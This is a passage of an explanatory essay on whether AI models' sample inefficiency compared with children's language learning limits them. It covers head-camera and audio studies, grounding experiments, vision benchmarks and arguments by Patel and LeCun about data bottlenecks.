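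He suggests two possible causes. Memory and the speed at which children recognise words improve greatly in the first three years, so an older child may get more from each sentence. Children also use the language they already have to work out new words. A child who knows "cup" and sees a cup beside an unfamiliar object can guess that an unknown name refers to the unfamiliar object. But he also cites a model by Mitchell and McMurray in which known words make later ones easier to learn, yet this alone could not produce acceleration. Simpler speech to younger children is an unlikely cause, since parents don't usually adjust their language closely to a child's level, and curricula rarely helped the BabyLM models.

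If the cause is maturation, more text will not reproduce it in a network whose design stays fixed throughout training, but a different kind of training might reproduce it if the cause is learning to learn. Frank mentions a recent experiment in which researchers trained models specifically to learn new words from a few examples.

Frank notes that his evidence comes from how well an equation fits the checklists, not from an experiment that changed how children learn. Parents also report what a child says, and a one-year-old may understand a word for months before being able to pronounce it, so some of the acceleration could come from learning to speak in general. The exponent κ also depends on the age from which evidence is counted. If children gathered no useful evidence about words before eight months, the same growth between 18 months and two years would require a κ of about 6.5, which is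 well below 10.6 but still far from constant returns.

The comparison doesn't rule out the senses as a cause, since the children could see and touch things and the models only had text. Perhaps a two-year-old learns names quickly because it already knows so much about the things being named. Sight alone is an unlikely explanation, given the progress of the blind children whom Landau and Gleitman followed. Researchers have to give a model both words and pictures to find out whether sight helps it.

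### Sixty-one hours with one child

In February 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University published the best-known experiment of this kind. They used video from a head camera that an Australian child called Sam wore on and off from the age of six months until just after his second birthday. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of his waking life, according to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI how kids learn language* (2024). The researchers paired 600,000 frames from the video with 37,500 utterances by his parents and other people nearby. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* puts the speech at about 250,000 words, roughly what an average child hears in two weeks.

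The model converts each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance occurred at the same moment, and less similar when they did not. Any single pairing may mislead the model. In one frame, for example, Sam looks at a shape sorter while a parent says "You like the string". But if people say "ball" more often when a ball is in view than when one isn't, the model should learn the link over many examples.

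The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures, one of which showed the right object. Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* reported that it chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* lists "ball", "cat" and "car" among the words it learned. The researchers also tried it on pictures of the same kinds of object from outside Sam's home. According to Washington Square News (2024), New York University's student newspaper, the model did best with things it had encountered often, such as apples and cribs, and struggled with knives.

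Some psychologists had argued that children need inborn assumptions to learn words, because a toddler who hears "ball" could take it to mean the ball, its colour, the sofa behind it or the time of day. Scientific American concluded that such assumptions aren't necessary for learning word meanings from little data. That conclusion seems right for the names of some common objects, but the model had an easier task than Sam because it received a written transcript.

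The experiment doesn't show that sight reduces the number of words a learner needs. A model trained without pictures can't match words to pictures, so it can't serve as a comparison. The model trained on Sam's recordings learned to link words to the appearance of things, which is only a small part of learning a language. A better experiment would train two models on the same speech, give only one of them images too, and then test both on language alone.

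### Eight hundred hours with many children

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), from Meta, Stanford and universities in Paris and Tokyo, made that comparison in *EgoBabyVLM* with a much larger set of recordings. They used 863 hours of BabyView video, 673 of which contain speech.

The researchers first measured how often people talk about what the child can see. They used CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, to rate how well each utterance matched the video frame from the same moment. They then shuffled the utterances and compared the two sets of ratings on a scale where 0 means that shuffling makes no difference and 1 means that it makes the greatest possible difference. Ordinary captioned photographs scored 0.92, while BabyView scored 0.01, or 0.06 with a newer rating model. By this measure, what adults say is almost unrelated to what is in front of the child at that moment.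 CLIP may miss some links that a person would notice, because it learned from captions, which rarely include remarks like "careful!" about a cup near the edge of a table.

The researchers trained two kinds of model on BabyView and on three collections of similar size, for comparison. One, CLIP+, matches pictures with words in much the same way as Sam's model. The other, LLaVA, learns to produce the words that go with a picture. In both cases, training followed three steps:

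1. A vision network learned from the pictures alone, without any words.
2. A text network learned from the transcripts alone, without any pictures.
3. The researchers joined the two networks and trained them on pictures and words together.

This is close to Browning and LeCun's account of how a child learns words. The researchers then tested each model in two ways. In the first set of tests, the model had to match words or short sentences with pictures. The roughly 3,700 questions covered nouns, properties and eight grammatical constructions, and used only vocabulary from the model's own training data. The second set, run before and after the third step, used text alone. The table's last two columns show the text scores for CLIP+. All scores are percentages, and guessing would get 50%.

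| Training data | Match between speech and picture | Picture test, CLIP+ | Picture test, LLaVA | Text tests, words only | Text tests, after adding pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras (BabyView) | 0.01 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 72.4 | 71.4 |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 0.02 | 50.8 | 49.3 | 75.2 | 73.0 |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1 | 51.5 | 77.9 | 72.3 |
| Captioned photographs | 0.92 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

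On BabyView, the models learned almost nothing about which words go with which pictures, and the pictures made their text scores slightly worse. The score of LLaVA's text network fell further, from 58.8% to 54.6%. Even when the pictures were captioned photographs, they added only 0.2 points to CLIP+'s text score, which is within the variation between runs. The models also didn't improve on the text tests' questions about visual properties, which a learner who had seen the things described ought to answer better.

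So adding pictures did not reduce the number of words these models needed. The choice of text network mattered much more. Before any training on pictures, the network in CLIP+ scored 72.4% on BabyView's transcripts, while the one in LLaVA scored 58.8% on the same words. Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2023 that pictures helped models learn word meanings when text was scarce, so the benefit may depend on the training method and on how researchers test for it.

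Lin and colleagues blame the weak match between speech and pictures. To test this, they attached captions to the wrong photographs. CLIP+'s score on the picture test fell from 66.5% to 64.6% with half the captions wrong, to 61.2% with three quarters wrong, and to chance when all were wrong. Such a model can evidently cope with many mismatches as long as some captions plainly describe the picture, but a parent's conversation provides far fewer such descriptions.

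The result appears weaker than that of the experiment with Sam, which used a similar method and one-fourteenth as much video, but the tests differ. Sam's model chose between familiar kinds of object, while the later test deliberately includes rare words and unfamiliar styles of picture, such as cartoons. The later models also learned from recordings of 31 children in different homes, so they had less chance to learn to recognize one family's toys. Lin and colleagues note that the robustness of what Sam's model learned is still an open question.

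Children do learn from this kind of experience, so they must be using something these models don't. Lin and colleagues suggest several possibilities. A parent may name a thing before fetching it or after putting it away, so a learner has to connect speech with what it sees shortly before or after. Babies follow other people's gaze and pointing, so they can tell what someone is talking about. They also act on things and see what happens. The models learned from separate frames, which contain no movement and none of the child's intentions.

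LeCun would probably blame the method as well. Stanford researchers have begun trying models that focus on causes and on how things change over time, according to Yeniçağ's *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor*, a Turkish newspaper article that gives no results. Lin and colleagues have turned their tests into a public competition in which models may learn only from the 863 hours.

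### Learning from sound, one day at a time

The models in these experiments received speech as text. Researchers at Princeton have tried to start from sound, using the most complete recordings so far of children's lives at home. In *The Richness of Experience*, a preprint from March, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of eight American children. The recordings yielded 1,900 to 6,600 hours of audio and 6 million to 27 million words per child. The word totals agree well with Frank's estimate that an average child hears about 19 million words in its first 34 months.

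The model starts with random numbers and no list of sounds or words. It learns as follows:

1. One network divides the sound into pieces lasting a fiftieth of a second and sorts similar pieces into categories.
2. Once the categories have settled, a second network learns to predict which category comes next.
3. When the second network can reliably predict a sequence, the model stores it in a dictionary. The sequence may be a word, part of a word or a short phrase.
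4. At the end of each simulated day, the model replays a limited amount of earlier speech, drawn mostly from recent days, and then moves on to the next day.

The categories gradually came to resemble the speech sounds of English. Each model's dictionary grew to thousands of words, closely following the monthly vocabulary reports from the child's parents. Raviv and colleagues describe replay as key to reproducing the children's progress. Replay is closer to a child's experience than BabyLM's ten passes through the whole text, because the model processes the recordings day by day and goes back over only some of them. The models' need for replay does not show whether children depend on it in the same way.

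The close match with each child is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers described a child's vocabulary growth with two numbers, the age at which the child knew half the words on the checklist and the steepness of the curve. The models differed only in three settings: the amount of replay, the number of updates per hour of speech and the learning rate. Adjusting these can make a model fit many different curves. The match is also between different achievements, since parents reported words that their child understood or said, whereas the model stored sequences of sound without their meanings.

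The models were trained on synthetic speech instead of the original recordings. Software transcribed the recordings, and a speech synthesiser turned the transcripts into clean audio. This process removed the echoes and background noise of a family home, along with much of the difficulty that a baby faces.

Unlike Frank's GPT-2 models, these models appear to learn faster over time, as the children do. Some of this speedup comes from the training schedule, which starts the second network after the first and gives the model more hours of speech a day as the simulated child gets older. Frank's κ measures how much more a learner gets from the same amount of speech, so one would have to estimate κ for the Princeton models to know whether they accelerate in his sense.

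The Princeton models were trained on audio without images, yet they learned to pick out words in continuous speech from no more words than a child hears. Sight therefore doesn't seem necessary for this part of language learning, which fits the fact that blind children learn to do it too. The study didn't include models trained on both audio and images, so it can't show whether images would have reduced the amount of speech needed.

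### What the recordings miss

Sam's camera missed about 99% of his waking hours, and the BabyView videos average only 28 hours for each of the 31 children. A model's success with so little data is informative because the child had all of that data and more, but a failure is much harder to interpret. If Lin and colleagues' models failed to learn a word, the children may have learned it from a hundred clear examples while the camera was off.

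The missing hours matter most for vocabulary. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Princeton team recorded 17 infants in 15 homes for about 12 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. Each home had its own stable vocabulary, which shorter or occasional recordings consistently failed to capture. Feng and Frank also found that vocabulary differs between homes, since nearly all of their models' difficulty with other homes came from a few unfamiliar words. An incomplete sample may do less harm to the learning of grammar, because the grammar a model learns differs so little from home to home. But the sample still has to be large enough, and even the 4.67 million words from all the BabyView children together amount to only about eight months of what one average child hears.

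A child's visual experience is harder to sample than the speech the child hears. The four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake for about 19 times the length of the video that Lin and colleagues used, mostly among the same people and things. A model trained on a few dozen hours of video from each of 31 homes has much less chance to learn about the people and things in any one home, and V-JEPA 2's internet video has the same drawback.

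The Princeton recordings come closest to covering whole days, but their cameras were only in the main living areas. They show the room around the child rather than the child's view, and nothing outside the home. Head cameras follow the child's view but run for only a few hours at a time. Neither kind of camera records the weight or feel of the objects a child handles.

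## What text alone teaches about the physical world

LeCun's sensory-bandwidth argument depends on the premise that text conveys very little about how objects, space and causes work. The BabyLM models' near-chance scores on world knowledge seem to support this premise, but those models were trained on only 100 million words. A better test needs models trained on far more text and no images.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

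A stronger version of the premise is that text alone cannot convey meaning, however much of it a model reads. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, usually what the speaker intends to communicate. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that e can convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A model that only predicts text receives the expressions but never the intentions, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation.

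Bender and Koller (2020) use a story to argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but in time it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. A doesn't notice during small talk. When she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about similar messages, and A still suspects nothing. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help her, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

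Bender and Koller typed A's plea into GPT-2, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would give A sensible advice. That is evidence against their prediction, but it is not conclusive, because chatbots go through further training after learning to predict text, and many have also trained on images. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that only predict text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from pictures paired with words, or from examples that people have labelled.

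"Climbing towards NLU" also rejects the reply that enough text would make up for the missing half of each pair. It argues that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. This argument is weak because a learner that picks up general patterns can respond to a message it has never seen. The octopus had also read only two people's messages, while a language model has read very many accounts of bears, sticks and weapons.

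Another of Bender and Koller's examples matters more for LeCun's argument. A model trained on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to indicate which words go with which photograph, still couldn't say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. It lacks a connection between words and things, and more visual data would not provide one. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. If Bender and Koller are right, the child's 115 terabytes of data are irrelevant.

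Bender and Koller claim that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn what those programs do when run. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that unit tests provide "partial grounding", but only if the developer has equipped the learner to recognise them. The developer may not need to do that, since a model that predicts text already has to predict the stated output. Ordinary English also preserves some of what its writers saw happen. Recipes describe what butter does in a hot pan, and accident reports describe what happened when a driver braked on ice.

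Both sides describe text as a projection. For Bender and Koller, the islanders' messages are a projection of what they meant, and the octopus cannot recover that meaning from them. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, describe the opposing Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that text and images are projections of the same world and that a powerful enough model could recover the world's structure from either. *Language writ large* takes a position between the two, holding that language models have no capacity to connect words with things but suggesting that constraints within language may explain some of their apparent understanding.

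Experiments can measure how much of the world's structure is preserved in text, though they can't settle what the word "meaning" should cover. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes comparing what a text-only model has learned about a concept with what a model given other kinds of input has learned. If there is no measurable difference, there is little reason to think the other input matters.

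### The layout of colours

Words may not be able to convey what red looks like, but they might still convey that red is closer to orange than to green. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for such relations in BERT and two similar networks, all trained only on text. They worked as follows:

1. They took a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 coloured chips, and kept the 18 most common names.
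2. They gave each name a position on a three-dimensional map of colour, by averaging the positions of the chips that people had called by that name. Distances on this map correspond to how different two colours look.
3. They put each name into sentences such as "the skirt is red" and recorded the numbers that the network used to represent it.
4. They checked whether names that were close together on the map were also close together in the network.

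The two arrangements matched weakly but more than chance would explain. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, BERT reached 0.24 in its best layer. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Larger versions of the networks generally did better, and warm colours matched better than cool ones.

A second test gave a much more impressive result, but it is probably easier than it sounds. The researchers fitted a formula that converts a network's numbers into positions on the colour map, then applied it to chips they had left out. With BERT, the formula explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did with randomly reassigned colours. However, many chips share a name, so a formula fitted to most of the green chips can place another green one even if the network has learned nothing about green. Programs that only count which words appear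 near each colour name scored 70 to 72 on the same measure, although they did worse than BERT on the first test.

Text therefore preserves some of the layout of colours, and even fairly small networks learn it. But a model can't work out from the layout which colour is which. The octopus could learn that orange lies between red and yellow and still be unable to pick the orange out of a bowl of fruit. In the second test, the researchers themselves supplied the link between words and colours when they fitted the formula.

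### Smell, touch and movement

Colour is only one property, and people write about it often. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Seven of the scales concern general qualities, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine. Six concern the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concern parts of the body. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it and how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

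The researchers gave the models and the people nearly the same instructions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while their successors, GPT-4 and Gemini, had also trained on images. The table shows the number of scales on which the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than people agree with one another.

| Model | Training data | General qualities (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Body parts (5 scales) |
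|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model matched people on any sense or body part, as LeCun would predict. But the models' ratings still partly agreed with people's. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that GPT-3.5's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.38 for the foot and leg, compared with more than 0.90 for pleasantness.

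The effect of images is less clear. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that are closely related to sight. In the 2023 version, the correlation with people's visual ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76. For the OpenAI models, a scale's closeness to sight accounted for 70% of the differences in improvement between scales, but for Google's it accounted for only 26%. Gemini had trained on video as well as images but didn't match people on any sense, including sight. The companies have published little about how else the newer models differ from the older ones, so some of GPT-4's improvement may have nothing to do with images.

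Xu and colleagues give two possible reasons why the models did worst on movement. People may seldom write about which muscles they use, or this knowledge may depend on having a body. LeCun's argument relies on the second explanation. If such descriptions are just rare, a model might learn about movement from more text, or from text chosen to include them.

The result also depends on how researchers ask. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which training models further on some of the human ratings substantially improved the models' own sensory and motor ratings. The added ratings contained new information, but they may also have taught the models to use knowledge they already had.

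*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two cognitive science experiments by asking 21 models to list properties of abstract concepts instead of giving ratings. It found a large and consistent gap between models and people in how their answers tied those concepts to experience. It also found features inside Google's Gemma models related to the senses, bodily states and social life. So a model can represent such information without using it to describe a concept, much as some blind people know the colours of fruit but don't sort fruit by colour. Some of the 21 models had probably trained on images, so the gap cannot be attributed to text-only training.

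Ratings of single words are also a narrow test of physical knowledge. A model could predict exactly how strongly people associate a cup with their hands and still fail to predict what happens when someone knocks the cup off a table.

### Learning to see from text

If text contains much of the structure of the visible world, a model that has read a lot of it should need little training with images to answer questions about pictures. Han and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Oxford, tested this by training more than a hundred models. Most had 3 billion parameters and read 30 billion tokens. The researchers varied the text and then gave the models the same training with images:

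1. A language model trained on text alone, from one source (such as mathematics, literature or food writing) or from a mixture.
2. The researchers connected it to an existing vision network, using a million captioned images to train the connection.
3. They trained the combined model on 3.5 million examples of questions and instructions, about 2 million of which included images.
4. They tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures, charts and diagrams.

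More text in the first step generally led to better answers about pictures in the last. Text describing how things look helped, but a small amount was enough. Text that involves reasoning, such as computer code, mathematics and academic writing, kept helping until it made up about three quarters of the total. The best mixture was about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description.

Han and colleagues conclude that text teaches a general ability to reason, which models can then apply to pictures. The benefit of reasoning text appeared with three different vision networks. Perception, such as reading small print or noticing a small object, depended more on the vision network and on the training with images. When the researchers removed the training examples about perception, scores on the perceptual tests fell most. These findings partly support LeCun's position, because they suggest that text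 is a poor substitute for looking when the task is to make out fine detail.

Choosing better text improved scores only slightly. Average scores ranged from 30.7% to 32.7% across the mixtures in the researchers' main search. They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, and the improved mixture raised the average from 37.3% to 38.6%. When asked for explanations, the models showed limited reasoning. Increasing the share of code-reasoning text from none to all of the training data roughly doubled the proportion of explanations that another model judged logically sound, from 4.5% to only 9.5%.

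Models can answer some questions about pictures without seeing the pictures. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models scored 42.9% without images on MMMU, one of the tests that Han and colleagues used. A model that has read more academic text may simply be better at guessing the answers to such questions.

The title *Learning to See Before Seeing* also overstates what these scores show, because the models had trained with images before the tests. Han and colleagues separately compared models trained only on text with a vision network. For each captioned picture in a set from Wikipedia, the vision network found the 20 most similar pictures, and a text-only model found the 20 most similar captions. The researchers then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap generally grew as the share of reasoning text in the model's training data rose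 to 75%, then fell at 100%. They suggest that a model trained only on reasoning text lacks the vocabulary to connect abstract structure with the things in the pictures.

The more striking example they cite is from Sharma and colleagues, who used language models to write programs that draw scenes. A vision network trained on the resulting images could then handle real photographs. To write such a program, a model has to specify shapes and their positions. Text therefore evidently contains more information about space than Browning and LeCun allowed when they argued that language is especially bad at conveying irregular shapes. Some of that information, though, may come from published drawing programs, which are more exact than descriptions in English.

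All of this concerns still pictures. Han and colleagues leave video, movement and causality to later research, and LeCun thinks text has least to offer on those subjects. The results count against the claim that text teaches a model next to nothing about the visible world, but they don't show that text teaches it how things fall, bend or break.

### Models that have seen pictures and still see badly

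BabyVision, which Chen and colleagues released in January 2026, tests skills that involve little language. Starting from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, they assembled 388 questions of 22 types. The tasks include following a tangled line to its end, finding the missing piece of a pattern, and counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the adults and some of the models.

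| | Fine differences | Following lines | Space | Patterns | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 92.3 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 97.8 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 46.2 | 43.4 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.3 | 34.9 | 35.2 | 54.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 23.3 | 16.9 | 20.9 | 29.4 | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.3 | 13.7 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 14.2 |

Gemini had the highest overall score of any model tested. Counting blocks was especially hard for the models. The best one was right 20.5% of the time, while the adults made no mistakes. These scores are from January 2026, and models released since then may do much better.

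Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged three, six, ten and twelve, with 20 in each group. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. This comparison is rough because it used so few questions and drew the children from a single school population. The test's name is also a little misleading, since the test includes tasks no baby can do, such as working out how a flat shape folds into a cube.

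Every model in the table had trained on images, so their failures bear on how a system learns to see and don't show what a model can learn from text alone. If anything, the results are a problem for LeCun's byte-count argument, because adding images to a language model's training did not give it the visual skills of a six-year-old. LeCun can reply that this supports his complaint about adding vision to language models, but that complaint could be right even if text were full of information about the physical world.

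Chen and colleagues similarly argue that the models turn a picture into something like a verbal description and reason from that, losing details that are hard to put into words. When Gemini traced a line in words, for instance, it switched to a different line at a crossing. The researchers also had image generators answer 280 of the questions by drawing on the picture, as a child might, and the best got 18.3% right. This figure can't be compared directly with the others, because image generators have weaknesses of their own and the scoring was different. Even so, drawing a path through a maze should have been much easier if putting pictures into words were the whole problem, but none of the three generators solved a single maze.

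## Whether a data gap implies a limit on ability

Even if the factual premises of both arguments are right, it doesn't follow that a model trained on text will never reach human level. Language models may learn from text far less efficiently than children do, but a slow learner can catch up with enough practice. And even if text leaves out part of what children learn through their senses, a learner can sometimes work out what a narrow source leaves out.

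### When inefficiency becomes a limit

If a model needs more practice than a person to master a skill, it will fall short only when developers can't supply that much. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says models need close to a million times as much as a person for language. Nobody has shown that the same factor holds for other skills, but it can serve as an illustration.

A model that needs a million times as much data as a person can still learn a skill, at some expense, if that much data can be collected. Patel's figure for a person is 200 million tokens of language, and a million times that is 200 trillion, which is within the range he gives for the leading models. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a fleet of 10,000 cars could record a million times that if each drove for 2,000 hours. A political adviser might learn to run a campaign by working on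 five elections, but nobody can hold five million elections for a model to practise on, so the same inefficiency is a barrier there.

A narrow source limits a learner's ability only if that ability requires something the source leaves out and the learner can't infer. Text seems to have such gaps, as the colour example showed. Being unable to recognise orange by sight would matter a great deal for a kitchen robot but hardly at all for a system that checks contracts. People born blind can't recognise it either, and that doesn't put them below human level. So how much a gap matters depends on which abilities "human level" covers.

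### What each conclusion requires

People draw three different conclusions from the comparison with children, and each needs premises of its own.

| Conclusion | What has to be true | What the comparison with a child shows |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone is insufficient | Human-level ability requires something that text doesn't contain and a model can't infer from it | Public text is limited in quantity, and a child also has other sources |
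| Current training methods are insufficient | These methods need more data of some essential kind than anyone can obtain | Developers use far more text than a child hears |
| Progress will stall | Current methods are insufficient, and nobody finds better ones in the period in question | Nothing about how fast research will go |

Whether text is sufficient and whether current methods are sufficient are separate questions. A better learner might reach human-level ability from text alone, and current methods might reach it with enough video. LeCun believes that text and current methods are both insufficient, but he does not expect progress to stall. According to The Next Web, he expects the next revolution in AI to come from systems that understand the physical world.

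A forecast that progress will stall needs evidence about what progress has depended on so far. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The newer text cut the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while the newer recipes cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

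If better data accounted for most of the improvement, a shortage of good data could slow progress. But the data got better because text was collected more widely and selected more carefully, which a token count doesn't measure. The experiment was also small. Its largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, is enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 1.7 billion tokens, so the relative contributions of data and recipes may be different for a leading model.

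Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes three kinds of data shortage: too little data like what a developer already has, too little better data, and too little data that covers new skills, such as operating the machines in a factory. LeCun's complaint that text leaves out the physical world is about the third kind. Forethought concludes that these shortages will slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, but won't prevent one. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* also describes a slowdown without predicting a halt, and argues that AI will probably need new methods to become sample-efficient.

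### Why Patel expects large effects anyway

Patel rejects the usual explanations of the gap, including the idea that a child's senses account for it. He treats sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence and sees little clear progress on it in the last few years. He thinks the models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data.

Patel includes reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in this. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check picks out the successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. He sees this as a way of turning computation into data. It works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, so developers also pay experts to demonstrate each skill. He mentions advertisements for people to convert old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings.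 Companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year.

Patel also cites as evidence an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't copy its developer's training tricks that way. If the tricks were driving progress, he argues, competitors would find it harder to catch up. This evidence is suggestive at best, because competitors can also learn the tricks when researchers publish their methods or change employers.

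Patel nevertheless expects AI to have large economic effects, because a company has to pay for the inefficient training only once. He imagines a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, who could then work on only one project at a time. A model can read all that code and then serve billions of sessions. If training it cost a billion dollars and it served ten billion sessions, the training would cost only ten cents per session. The everyday tasks of accountants, analysts and programmers are also common enough for developers to train models on them directly.

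The word-count argument therefore fails as a forecast about any work that developers can prepare a model for. Even if its third step is entirely correct, and the child has some capacity for learning that the model lacks, the model may still be able to do the work.

### Work that nobody can rehearse

Patel's argument doesn't extend to jobs that regularly present problems unlike anything in the training data, because a developer can't train a model for those problems in advance. He thinks software engineering is one of these jobs, although many people expect AI to take over programming first. He would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in June 2026, largely because AI makes their work more valuable.

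He develops the point in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he asks why models have improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites and programs than at writing code. Success is easy to check in both cases. But a developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same piece of unfinished software and let them all try to complete it. A thousand copies can't practise buying the same item on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, though for now that takes a lot of human labour. (He also blames a lack of good visual training data and the amount of context that video uses up.)

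Nobody can build a simulation of an election, a court case or a new company that is accurate enough to practise on. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the events with one decision changed to see whether it mattered. To become good at such work, a model would have to learn a lot from very few cases.

Optimists reply that only training is inefficient. In Patel's summary of their argument, a new employee may need six months to become useful, but a model with a large enough context could take in the equivalent of those six months and learn the job in one long session. Charlie O'Neill, replying to Patel, agrees that the millionfold gap is real but says it measures "the wrong loop". The BabyLM results lend some support to the idea that inefficient training may produce an efficient learner, because the ability to learn from context seems to appear only after billions of tokens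 of training.

Patel calls it an open empirical question whether that learner could run a company. He is doubtful, partly because Amodei told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If practice on short tasks does not fully prepare a model for long ones, practice on office tasks may not prepare it for founding a business. A model also loses what it learns in a session unless someone finds a way to store it in the model's weights.

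AI companies also hope to close the data gap by automating AI research and having the automated researchers discover a more efficient way to learn. In the sequence Transformer describes, models first become good enough at programming to do AI research, then generate their own practice material, and finally develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person and needs little real-world data. If this worked, the gap would be temporary. However, AI research is partly the kind of work Patel worries about, because large experiments are expensive and nobody can run a thousand copies of each.

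### Cars and robots

LeCun thinks the effects of inefficient learning already show in machines that have to act in the physical world. On 22 November 2026, just after Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive wherever and whenever a person could. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes the post. He contrasted the 20 hours a teenager needs to learn to drive with the "billions of hours of training data" that the car companies have. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without any training, and that robots also compare badly with cats.

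Another user raised the familiar objection that a teenager learning to drive already has years of experience. Patel's version of the comparison counts those 16 or so years of physical experience, and he still finds that Tesla and Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. At 16 waking hours a day, 16 years come to about 93,000 hours, so the companies' total would be about 90 million to 900 million hours. Counting those years makes the gap much smaller, but it is still very large.

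Driverless cars do carry paying passengers, as a second user told LeCun, so the inefficiency made them slow and expensive to develop but did not prevent them. Like Byrnes's version of the driving challenge, the example counts against the learning methods rather than against text, because the billions of hours are recordings from the road.

Handling objects is a clearer continuing weakness. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* explains it through the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a simulation and the real world. The robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, collecting what it called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Researchers who tried to teach a robot to hammer a nail by trial and error in simulation had much less success. Walking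 is easier to simulate because the floor stays still. A hammer twists and slips in the hand, and a small error in simulating those forces can teach the robot a technique that fails with a real hammer. Ropes, balloons and half-full glasses of wine are even harder to simulate.

Without a good simulation, a company has to pay people to demonstrate each task or let an incompetent robot practise in the real world, and both are slow. Patel writes that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks, although a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Like many robotics experts, Understanding AI's writer doubts that general-purpose robots will be ready for widespread commercial use in the next few years.

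The availability of easy, repeatable practice is a better explanation of which skills machines have learned than the difference between text and the senses. Robots have learned to walk, which is as physical a skill as hammering. Nobody knows how to train a model to win elections, even though a campaign consists largely of words. LeCun could accept part of this, since he told Fridman that intelligence might be grounded in a simulated world. But his comparison of what a child sees with the text on the internet doesn't take practice into account.

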